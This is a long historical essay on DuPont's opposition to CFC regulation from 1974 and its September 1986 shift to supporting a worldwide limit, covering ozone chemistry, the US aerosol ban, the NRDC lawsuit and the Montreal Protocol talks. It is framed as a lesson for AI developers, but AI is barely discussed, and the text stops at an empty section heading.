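# DuPont's 1986 Reversal on CFC Regulation and What It Suggests About Leading AI Developers

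## CFCs and DuPont's opposition to regulating them, 1974–1985

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, solvents and foaming agents. They destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs and sold them under the brand name Freon. From 1974 it argued against restricting them, but in September 1986 it called for a worldwide limit. A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that capped and then cut CFC production.

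Leading AI developers now face a similar choice about whether to resist or support legal limits on their own products. DuPont's reversal is hard to understand without the decade before it, when the company fought one set of limits and lost, while its European competitors carried on much as before.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont went on to make them for decades. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's CFC strategy written with help from company officials, attributes Freon's success to two advantages over earlier refrigerants: it was nontoxic and fairly cheap to produce. Other uses followed. CFC-12 cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, CFC-11 formed the bubbles in insulating foam, CFC-113 cleaned metal and electronic parts, and both CFC-11 and CFC-12 propelled hairspray and deodorant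 from spray cans. In the early 1970s, spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use.

The stability that made CFCs safe to use in a kitchen also made them a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and some last for more than 120 years, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where most of the planet's ozone lies. Sunlight there has enough energy to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary two-atom oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine. Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Because the chlorine acts as a catalyst and is not used up, a single atom can destroy a great many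 ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it.

CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that the damage comes long after they are emitted and continues after emissions stop. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, a proposed rule in the Federal Register (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the ozone layer would need many decades, perhaps more than a century, to return to past levels. CFCs also spread around the globe, so a can of hairspray sold in Frankfurt thins the ozone over Ohio as much as one sold in Cleveland does, and no country could protect the ozone above it by controlling only its own factories.

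The British scientist James Lovelock built an instrument sensitive enough to detect traces of CFCs and found that nearly all of the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, reported in *Nature* that these CFCs could break down in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. At a news conference, they warned that even a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and a ban on CFC spray cans.

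### DuPont's place in the industry

By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) listed DuPont's four domestic rivals as Allied Chemical, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Pennwalt and Racon. Its main competitors abroad were Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem. Shipping CFCs was expensive relative to their price, so producers mostly sold close to their plants, and the American and European markets were largely separate. DuPont was unusual among the large producers in having a substantial position in the United States, Europe and Japan.

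DuPont was the dominant firm, meaning that its market share and technical standing were large enough for its choices to change what rivals and governments expected. Legislators and customers had to take it into account when DuPont said CFCs could or could not be replaced, whereas the same claim from a small producer would have persuaded few people.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, even though the company dominated the market. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, from March 1988, put DuPont's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of world supply. This was roughly 2% of the company's total sales. Margins were also low. After-tax operating income from the CFC business was about 1.6% of its sales between 1974 and 1979 and about 3% in the early 1980s. DuPont could have survived the loss of Freon without much difficulty, but the division that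 made it and the customers who had built their equipment around it had much more at stake.

### The 1975 pledge and the case for waiting

DuPont was interested in where its CFCs went before anyone claimed they were harmful. In 1972 it invited the world's CFC makers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, explaining that nearly a billion pounds of the compounds were escaping into the air each year and that it would be prudent to study the effects. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman et al., 2018), 19 companies then set up a joint research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on academic and government science.

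After Molina and Rowland's paper linked CFCs to ozone depletion, DuPont argued that the theory was unproven and that Congress and the regulators could safely wait two or three years while researchers tested it. To make the delay acceptable, the company promised to stop making the compounds if they proved harmful. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign paper hostile to the company, a New York Times advertisement of June 30, 1975 made the promise conditional on "reputable evidence" that the compounds endangered health by depleting ozone. Company officials repeated the promise elsewhere in slightly different words, sometimes using the phrases "credible research" and "significant threat to health or the environment".

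With this public pledge, DuPont, the largest producer, conceded that it might have to give up a profitable chemical. But it did not specify how much ozone loss would count, who would decide, or when the question would be reviewed, so the company kept the power to judge whether the condition had been met. Most voluntary commitments of this kind share that weakness. The pledge still had some force because outsiders could quote it back to DuPont, as a group of US senators did in 1988.

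While making the promise, DuPont warned about the economic cost of acting early. A spokesman put the industries connected with CFCs at more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs. These figures covered every industry that used CFCs, including refrigeration and air conditioning, and did not measure the cost of any particular restriction. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) joined the move to ban CFC aerosols, it published an EPA estimate that the aerosol industry might lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years (CPSC, 1977). Consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year, since sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. The highest predicted loss was about 3% of the sum DuPont had cited, but the two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because the ban covered only the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace.

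Accounts differ on how hard DuPont fought regulation in these years. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom spent their careers on ozone protection, describe a vicious campaign that included full-page advertisements against the science, efforts to blacklist researchers, and a trade magazine's suggestion that Rowland and Molina were working for the KGB. They blame most of this on the aerosol trade and CFC makers in general, and do not trace the worst of it to DuPont. The campaign paper attributes to DuPont's chairman the remark that ozone depletion was "a science fiction tale", but its quotations were chosen to be damaging.

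According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the industry's habit of fighting every environmental bill did it more harm than good. In 1976 he had a senior colleague work with Congress and the EPA on the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made companies pay for testing new chemicals. In 1980 DuPont broke with its own trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites. During the same years it resisted limits on Freon. DuPont therefore did not object in general to binding rules, meaning limits or duties that law or treaty can enforce. It was willing to help write rules that applied across the chemical industry, but it opposed one that singled out a product for which it was the chief supplier.

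In hindsight, the industry-funded research was the best part of the response. It gave DuPont time, which the company openly said it wanted. But the money also went to real measurements by independent academics, and Andersen and colleagues, who are critical of the industry's early conduct, credit it with speeding up the later investigation of ozone loss over Antarctica.

### The aerosol ban and what it cost

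Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before the government acted. In 1975 S.C. Johnson, a large buyer of propellants, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer-goods companies followed, and some ran ads against rivals that still used CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the EPA's figures, CFCs released from American aerosols fell some 40% before any federal ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

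In 1975 a federal task force recommended that agencies restrict CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, confirmed the danger. The academy did so in September 1976. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and Oregon passed a ban. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health. The agency did not have to prove that depletion was happening, which removed the legal basis for DuPont's argument that regulators should wait for proof.

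In March 1978 the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. Producers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on October 15, 1978, manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them two months later, and interstate shipments had to end in April 1979. The agencies exempted a few products, including some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance sprays. American aerosol use of CFCs eventually fell by roughly 95%.

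CFC producers had built plants for a market that included spray cans, and the loss of that demand left them with so much idle capacity that none could raise prices. Maxwell and Briscoe find that the average price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not by enough to restore profits, and it had to give large customers substantial volume discounts.

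ICI and Atochem, by contrast, went on selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. Sweden, Norway and Canada did ban the sprays, but these were small markets. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to prevent any increase in capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and to cut the use of both in aerosols by at least 30% from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. This was far less than the 95% cut in the United States, and the limit on capacity still allowed firms to produce more from their existing plants.

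Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and the other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the government's unilateral ban. The estimate deserves some caution. They do not explain how it was made, and they attribute the whole loss to the ban, although about two-fifths of the aerosol volume had already disappeared by 1977 because shoppers and consumer-goods companies had turned away from CFCs. American producers lost share mainly because their home market shrank while the European one did not. Shipping costs kept the two markets separate, so European firms were not taking DuPont's customers. The ban made the loss of aerosol sales permanent and nearly total. DuPont had wanted to offer aerosol makers a less damaging compound, and complained that the timetable left it without a replacement to sell.

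### A second round, 1980–1985

The EPA had said from the start that it would look next at refrigeration, air conditioning and the other commercial uses. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that if the world went on releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone. In response, the EPA's deputy administrator, Blum, told a meeting of governments in Oslo in April 1980 that the United States would propose to hold its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year (Blum, 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). World production in 1977 had been about 1,927 million pounds, so the proposed ceiling would have covered somewhat under a third of the total. Blum acknowledged that no single country's action, "regardless of how severe", would ever eliminate the problem.

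In October the EPA published a formal notice that it was considering an immediate freeze, with tradable permits to divide the allowed amount of CFCs among the industries that used them. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the agency meant to ban CFCs eventually. The agency mentions only the freeze and the permits in its later summary of the notice, but a producer could easily have seen a freeze as a first step toward a ban.

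DuPont responded by helping to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC producers and the companies that bought from them. Including the buyers made the lobby more sympathetic than a handful of chemical firms defending their own sales, because the buyers were numerous and included makers of refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and electronics. The Alliance had little to do at first. Most Americans believed the problem had ended when CFCs were taken out of spray cans, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, did not want further rules.

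For a time, scientific findings also favored DuPont's position. Researchers had begun to model several gases at once, and found that rising carbon dioxide and methane could offset part of the damage from chlorine. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss in reports in 1982 and 1983. Maxwell and Briscoe say the estimate fell from 10–15% to 2–4%, while Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* gives a smaller revision, to perhaps half the 1979 figure. Opponents of regulation in Congress used the 1982 report, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. World CFC use was also roughly level in the early 1980s, partly because of the recession. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

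DuPont had a case for delay on the narrow question of measurement. The campaign paper quotes the company in 1979 as insisting that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion, and an international assessment led by the World Meteorological Organization, completed in the mid-1980s, still found no statistically significant trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. (It did find a decline of 0.2–0.3% a year at an altitude of about 40 kilometers, which increases lower down had masked.) But Molina and Rowland had predicted a loss that would build up over decades, so the failure to detect it after ten years was weak evidence against them. DuPont's pledge to act on evidence of harm was also flawed, because CFCs stay in the air for a century and much of the harm would be unavoidable by the time such evidence existed.

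Governments, meanwhile, had been negotiating under the United Nations Environment Programme since 1982, and in March 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The treaty obliged its members to cooperate in research, monitoring and the exchange of information. Governments failed to agree on limits for any chemical, and the convention mentions CFCs only in an annex, on a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. It put no binding rule on CFC producers, but its practical value was as a framework to which governments could later add one.

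Two months later, in May 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica between September and November had fallen by around 40% since the late 1970s. Japanese researchers had published signs of the loss the year before without recognizing their significance. The size of the loss, soon known as the ozone hole, astonished atmospheric scientists, whose models had not predicted it. The British team blamed CFCs, a conclusion that Andersen and colleagues acknowledge went beyond the team's evidence. For the next two years, scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. Meanwhile, worldwide CFC production had been growing again since 1983, by about 5% a year, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the decline in spray-can use.

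According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's managers came out of these years convinced that activists had distorted public opinion and that regulators had followed the public rather than the science. The managers had also learned the effects of a domestic-only rule, which binds one country's firms but not their foreign rivals. The aerosol ban had idled American plants and held down American prices while ICI and Atochem kept selling, which reduced the ban's benefit to the ozone layer. DuPont therefore argued between 1980 and 1986 that any further controls should be international.

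It is hard to tell how sincere DuPont was in taking that position. A company that wanted equal treatment would have taken it, but so would one that wanted no controls at all, since governments had negotiated for three years without agreeing to a single limit. The Clean Air Act made it risky for DuPont to use the argument to stall, because the EPA could still act alone and on incomplete evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the agency use that power. If the suit succeeded, DuPont would face a second domestic-only rule, this time on refrigerants, foams and solvents, which made up nearly all of its remaining CFC business.

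## DuPont's September 1986 statement

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) based its 1984 lawsuit on the EPA's own notice of October 1980, which had described continuing CFC emissions as a significant and growing threat to health and called substantial cuts the only acceptable long-term strategy. The Clean Air Act required the EPA's administrator to propose controls once he judged that harm from a substance could reasonably be anticipated. According to *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989), a legal study of American CFC rules, NRDC argued that the 1980 notice amounted to that judgment, so the administrator had to propose rules. The EPA under President Reagan had taken a different view, telling Congress in 1983 that there were significant gaps in the science and that it had no immediate plans to regulate further.

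### The court's timetable

DuPont took part in the case through its trade association, the Alliance, which asked to join the suit as a defendant so that it could participate in any settlement talks. The court agreed in March 1985. The EPA and NRDC settled that December, and on May 17, 1986, Judge Richey of the federal district court in Washington approved a timetable. The EPA had to publish either proposed rules or its reasons for proposing none by May 1, 1987, and a final decision by November 1, 1987. The court later pushed both dates back by several months.

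The order left the EPA free to decide against new rules. Deborah Kennedy, a State Department lawyer, told her superiors this in July 1986 and added that an appeals court would defer to the agency unless its decision was "arbitrary and capricious". But the EPA would have to justify doing nothing on a record that included its own 1980 warning. Eleven months later, in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, Kennedy's superior, Colson (1987), endorsed the firmer assessment that, because of what was by then on the record about the risk of ozone depletion, the courts would not uphold a decision to take no action. DuPont had already changed its position, so the memo is only indirect evidence of how the legal odds looked in 1986.

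The EPA's leaders were also giving producers reason to expect regulation. In January 1986 the agency published a plan for more research and a larger American role in international talks. Two months later its administrator, Lee Thomas, told a workshop that the EPA did not need to observe ozone depletion before deciding whether to regulate. Nangle quotes him as wanting "to avoid letting today's 'risk' become tomorrow's 'crisis.'" That spring NRDC's David Doniger warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump," and environmental groups called for immediate cuts.

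If the EPA acted without a treaty, the result would be another domestic-only rule. In NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published decades later, Doniger says the settlement gave his side leverage because the Reagan administration knew that without a treaty, only American companies would be barred from using CFCs. He has an interest in crediting the suit, but internal government documents support his account. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, describes a 1987 State Department warning that if the treaty failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to impose unilateral cuts, at American industry's expense.

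### Why an 85% cut

The size of the possible cut in CFC production mattered as much as its likelihood. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the summer of 1986, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

Such a large number follows from how slowly CFCs leave the air. Let E be the amount emitted each year, C the amount already in the atmosphere, and T the average number of years a molecule survives. Sunlight destroys about C/T each year, so the stock changes by

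E − C/T

and stops growing only when E falls to C/T. If that takes an 85% cut, then nature is removing only about 15% as much as people are adding. British government scientists later arrived at similar figures. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament's proceedings, their review group calculated that emissions of CFC-11 would have to fall by 77% and those of CFC-12 by 85% to hold chlorine concentrations steady.

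The same equation shows that a freeze on emissions would still let the gas build up in the atmosphere. With emissions E held constant, the stock C keeps rising until removal, C/T, equals E. If removal starts at 15% of emissions, the stock levels off only after growing to nearly seven times its starting size, which would take well over a century for a gas that lasts about 120 years. A freeze would still be much better than continued growth in emissions, under which the stock never levels off.

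DuPont therefore faced the possibility of a domestic rule that would remove most of its American CFC business while its foreign rivals kept theirs. Maxwell and Briscoe write that Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, both believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it.

### The Freon division's review

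In June 1986 Steed, a chemical physicist by training, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont had hired in the early 1980s, began a systematic review of the evidence. They had new production data, not a new theory of ozone chemistry. DuPont had helped the industry collect the data through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, and the figures confirmed that CFC use was growing again. The company's scientists expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely.

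Forecasts of ozone loss depended heavily on whether emissions grew. The reassuring estimates of the early 1980s, which put eventual loss at 2–4%, assumed that emissions would stay roughly level. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in February on an EPA study that assumed growth. The study projected a 26% loss by 2075 if emissions grew 2.5% a year. At 4.5%, the loss might reach 60% by the middle of the century. Nangle writes that researchers at a 1984 scientific meeting in Munich had also presented evidence that doubling the amount of CFCs would multiply the depletion by four to six.

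Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in the World Meteorological Organization's 1985 assessment and found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that production should be held at its existing level, and DuPont's senior management agreed.

The timing makes it hard to separate science from politics in DuPont's decision. The review began within weeks of the court order, and one of the two men who carried it out already expected strict domestic rules. But the finding did not depend on those expectations. Anyone who ran the standard models with production rising by several percent a year would have got much the same answer, as the EPA already had. Political pressure better explains why DuPont did the review that summer, since output had been growing again since 1983. The choice of remedy also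 suggests that DuPont was not guided by science alone. A scientist who wanted to stop chlorine accumulating would have recommended a cut on the scale the EPA was describing. A freeze at existing levels ruled out the scenarios with the worst ozone losses while leaving DuPont's current sales intact.

### The argument Glas made

DuPont made its new position public in September 1986, after waiting for the Alliance to announce its own. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon Products Division, set it out in a statement he sent to interested parties with a circular letter dated September 26. The journal *Environmental Conservation* printed the text that winter.

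Glas began by defending the company's record. He wrote that DuPont had opposed further rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s because scientists expected to resolve the main questions fairly quickly, while any ozone loss would happen slowly. He added that world production was not growing at the time, so waiting did not make the problem much worse.

He explained that neither was still true. Twelve years of research had taught scientists a good deal, but also how complicated the atmosphere was, and they would need "many more years" to understand it adequately. Some of the key uncertainties could take decades to resolve. CFC production had also returned to the level of the mid-1970s, before the aerosol bans.

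Glas maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger to health or the environment. But every model predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and nobody could say how much growth below that was safe. He concluded that it "now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" while research continued.

If emissions grew at about 5% a year, as production was then growing, they would triple in roughly 23 years and reach five times their starting level in 33. Even at half that rate, they would triple in about 45 years. Some of the growth in this period was faster. Representative Henry Waxman told a hearing in early 1987 that American production had risen 14% for CFC-12 and 24% for CFC-11 in the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*.

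Glas's second reason had played little part in the earlier dispute. CFCs also trap heat, and together with carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide they might warm the planet enough to raise sea levels and alter rainfall. Here too, he said, scientists did not know how much warming to expect or when, and would not for many years.

Since 1974, DuPont had used scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Glas now used it as a reason to set a limit, without claiming that the evidence of harm had become much stronger. This change of principle brought the company close to the standard in the Clean Air Act. It did not affect DuPont's 1975 pledge, because Glas still treated the danger as unproven. He did not mention the pledge.

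### A worldwide limit

Glas wrote that only cooperation among countries would work, because ozone depletion and warming were global problems and controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions". DuPont therefore supported a protocol, or supplementary agreement, to the Vienna Convention that would limit emissions worldwide.

When governments failed to agree on CFC controls at Vienna in 1985, they passed a resolution calling for a workshop on the economics of CFCs and for further negotiations leading to a diplomatic conference. The United States ratified the Vienna Convention in August 1986, and formal negotiations on a protocol were due to begin that December. DuPont's September statement therefore endorsed a process that was already under way, but whose outcome governments had not yet settled.

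In the statement, Glas also asked the EPA to use regulatory negotiation, a procedure in which an agency works out a rule with the affected parties before formally proposing it. He wanted an advisory committee of CFC producers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies. Any consensus it reached could guide the State Department in the treaty talks and form the basis for further American rules "consistent with international agreements".

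This request has attracted less attention than the call for a limit, but it bore directly on the threat from the lawsuit. Under the court's timetable, the EPA would decide on domestic rules by a fixed date, with or without a treaty. Under DuPont's proposal, producers and their customers would help draft the American position, and domestic rules would follow from whatever the rest of the world accepted. Kennedy had written in July that the domestic and international tracks could proceed separately but that "at some point it makes sense for them to come together", and DuPont wanted that to happen before the EPA acted alone.

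### What DuPont did not concede

Glas supported a limit but did not propose a cut or a phase-out. He gave no figure, base year or date for the limit, although the company's internal review had recommended holding production at existing levels. A treaty that let emissions grow slowly could have satisfied his wording. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reads the statement as support for rules that would cap future growth in emissions, and the text supports no stronger reading.

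Glas also did not concede that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer. He cited measurements that showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years, and model runs that predicted no significant change for at least several decades. Those claims were defensible as global averages, but he did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole, which the models he cited had failed to predict. The journal's editor added a footnote to this passage, directing readers to a comment by Rowland and to a statement from the U.S. National Ozone Expedition, which had gone to Antarctica to study the hole.

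The claim that current emissions were safe was the weakest part of the case. Emissions held at the 1986 level would go on adding chlorine to the atmosphere for more than a century, so the danger depended on the accumulated stock and not just on each year's emissions. DuPont's scientists understood this well, since the models they used tracked that stock. The claim was true only in the narrow sense that no one expected serious harm in the next few years.

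DuPont held to this position for at least another year. When governments reached agreement in Montreal in September 1987, DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte said the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis of the ethics of DuPont's CFC strategy in which Smith (1998) says the company lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for deeper reductions than governments had planned. Her evidence is a remark at a 1990 congressional hearing about a position DuPont had announced "not much more than about a year ago", which would fit a date after the treaty much better than one before it.

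Even so, this was a large shift for the industry. Before the science was settled, DuPont accepted that governments should impose a binding worldwide limit on a product it sold. Maxwell and Briscoe call the decision the critical moment of the controversy. They also argue that DuPont and the other producers understood that a worldwide freeze was a first step toward replacing CFCs, because customers in growing markets would not keep using a chemical they might be unable to buy.

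### The five-year estimate

Glas ended the statement by discussing substitutes. DuPont had begun looking for them in the mid-1970s, he wrote, and in 1980 had published its finding that several compounds met the environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs. One of them, CFC-22 (later renamed HCFC-22), was already in large-scale production. It could replace CFC-12 in more refrigeration and air conditioning if manufacturers developed suitable equipment.

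Neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to make that change or to sell the other compounds. Glas wrote that if the "necessary incentives" existed, producers could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, the time they would need to finish toxicity tests, design and build plants, and adapt the equipment that used the chemicals. He promised to share DuPont's updated assessment of the substitutes with the EPA and customers in the coming months, and said the company was also studying ways to recover CFCs and reduce leaks. By the time of the Montreal agreement, Forte estimated that alternatives would take five to seven years and cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

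Glas did not say what the incentives should be. The worldwide limit on CFCs that he had asked for a few paragraphs earlier would provide one, because it would make CFCs scarcer and their replacements easier to sell.

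## How industry and governments moved toward the Montreal Protocol, 1986–1987

The Alliance had already endorsed international controls on CFCs when DuPont sent its letter of September 26, 1986. Historians disagree about whether DuPont led the industry or followed the Alliance. Falkner writes that DuPont took the lead among producers and "single-handedly destroyed" their united front. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont held back until the Alliance had announced its own change. Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, dates the Alliance's move to August 1986. In a reply published in the online magazine Grist, he describes it as cautious support for something like a freeze at current emissions. Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, puts the announcement in September in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his Senate testimony almost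 two decades later.

The Alliance therefore spoke first, by weeks or perhaps only days, but that is weak evidence that it led. Its roughly 500 member companies could hardly have backed a cap that their largest producer opposed, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials worked through the Alliance to win over CFC buyers. Most likely, DuPont changed its mind over the summer, persuaded its customers, and let the Alliance speak first so that nobody could accuse DuPont of deserting them. The trade journal that Maxwell and Briscoe cite for the order of events headlined its report "DuPont Leads Industry Shift on CFCs". Falkner is probably right about DuPont's influence, but "single-handedly" is too strong. Smith writes that DuPont's peers in the Alliance felt betrayed when it abandoned their common position. That fits March 1988, when DuPont promised on its own to stop making CFCs, much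 better than 1986.

Parson describes the other large American producers as moving through the Alliance too. The endorsement committed them to little, but their customers were still nervous. McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), the transcript of a British libel trial, includes a July 1987 trade article about makers of plastic foam, who used 30% of the CFCs consumed in the United States. John McKirdy, a Dow Chemical manager, had told a press conference that April that the plastics industry supported a global cap on production. He also warned that if governments acted now, "a ban or limit on CFCs could be a disaster". These remarks are consistent only if the cap was some way above what his industry was using.

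### Why European producers held back

DuPont's Joe Steed tried to persuade the other big chemical companies through the Chemical Manufacturers Association. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. Parson says DuPont had no such breakthrough, but ICI and Atochem could not know that.

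In January 1987 the European producers' technical committee accepted that governments might limit world output, but only at levels that allowed some continued growth. This was less strict than the freeze DuPont and the Alliance had in mind. Falkner notes that Atochem kept opposing the treaty until the negotiations ended.

European governments had stayed aligned with their CFC producers. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Community (EC) relied on voluntary codes of practice for companies that used CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents, with a review due by 1988. Apart from the cut in aerosols, the EC's binding rule was its 1980 limit on production capacity, which still let a producer using two-thirds of its plant raise output by half. Capacity limits were still under consideration in September 1986, when governments met for a workshop in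 Leesburg, Virginia, two weeks before DuPont's letter. One workshop paper, circulated by UNEP (1986), argued that nothing in international law prevented a worldwide cap on capacity.

Benedick says that company executives often served on official European delegations, and that the Americans once found an EC negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead, which suggests that industry helped write the EC's position. He also says that in 1985 the British government stopped financing the Antarctic mission that had discovered the ozone hole, "for obvious political motives", and that the American manufacturers' association replaced the money. His explanation of the British decision is an opponent's guess, but the American companies' funding fits their long-standing policy of paying for measurements.

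### The American proposal and DuPont's freeze

The State Department set out its principles for a treaty on November 3, 1986, five weeks after DuPont's letter. At negotiations in Geneva on December 1–5, the United States urged other nations to freeze CFC production and eventually eliminate it, according to *U.S. Urges Other Nations' Ban on Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* in the environmental newsletter RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the American target was a 95% reduction by the end of the century.

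DuPont officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Parson writes that throughout the negotiations DuPont and the other American firms "screamed bloody murder", insisting that they had never agreed to elimination or even to cuts of 50%. They felt the government was punishing them for accepting some regulation. Greenpeace, in its hostile history of the company, reports that DuPont told Congress in 1987 that no imminent crisis demanded unilateral regulation. On the day governments signed the treaty, the Alliance was still pointing out that even a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000.

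DuPont followed the talks closely, and Joseph Glas wrote a published account of the Geneva session. The company cared about both the size of the cuts and how negotiators would count CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its support depended on American officials ensuring that no provision gave European producers a competitive advantage.

The counting rule could easily have done so. For the second session, in Vienna in February 1987, the State Department proposed to limit each country's consumption, which it defined as

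production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed.

If the treaty had capped production alone, countries that imported their CFCs would have had no allowance. They would have depended on what the exporting countries chose to sell them, and the exporters would have kept their existing foreign markets. Under a consumption limit, each importing country has an allowance it can use to buy from any producer in the treaty, so producers have to compete for the sale.

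In April 1987 atmospheric scientists met in Würzburg, West Germany, to run different computer models on the same sets of proposed controls. The organizers passed the results to the negotiators before their third session, according to the official record (UNEP, 1987). Delegates could then compare the ozone loss that each model predicted for the same limits, which made it harder to dismiss a proposal by citing whichever model suited them. At the end of the month the negotiators agreed in principle to freeze CFCs in 1990 at 1986 levels and to cut emissions by 20% by 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). American experts said this was not enough. By then, DuPont's position was the least demanding part of the draft.

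European governments then moved further, even though their producers had not. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992), a study based on more than 35 interviews, cites a May 1987 report that West Germany was working toward eliminating CFCs by 2000. According to Haas, the EC formed its initial positions in a small committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers, each of whom served for six months. Britain had held the chair in the second half of 1986, so it left the committee in the middle of 1987. The committee could then support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee, which worked by consensus. The European Commission asked for authority to sign only on September 11, 1987, five days before the ceremony, and ministers gave it by an urgent written procedure (Hansard 1988).

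### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

In May 1987 opponents of regulation within the administration tried to reverse the American position. They also tried to remove the chief negotiator, Benedick, who says they belittled the science and claimed that people could deal with the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan personally reaffirmed the policy of strong controls.

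Benedick says American industry stayed "conspicuously aloof" from the campaign against the treaty. This may have been the most useful thing the companies did, because opponents in the government could argue about the cost to business, but businesses were not asking them to stop the negotiations. DuPont also had a practical reason to stay out. If the treaty failed, unilateral cuts were likely to follow, and DuPont would have borne more of them than any other company.

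Benedick's stronger claim that industry "fully endorsed" Reagan's position for the final talks in Montreal is hard to accept, because Parson describes the producers as protesting throughout, and DuPont's spokeswoman was still objecting to the cuts on signing day. DuPont accepted the treaty as an alternative to stricter domestic law.

Late in the negotiations, the United States also proposed a much higher threshold for bringing the treaty into force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, the change would have given a potential veto to any country that made at least 10% of the world's CFCs, including Japan and the Soviet Union. Several American allies opposed it, and environmental groups denounced it. The higher threshold would have protected American producers from rivals in countries outside the treaty, as DuPont had always asked. It would also have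 helped opponents of the treaty by making it harder to bring into force.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

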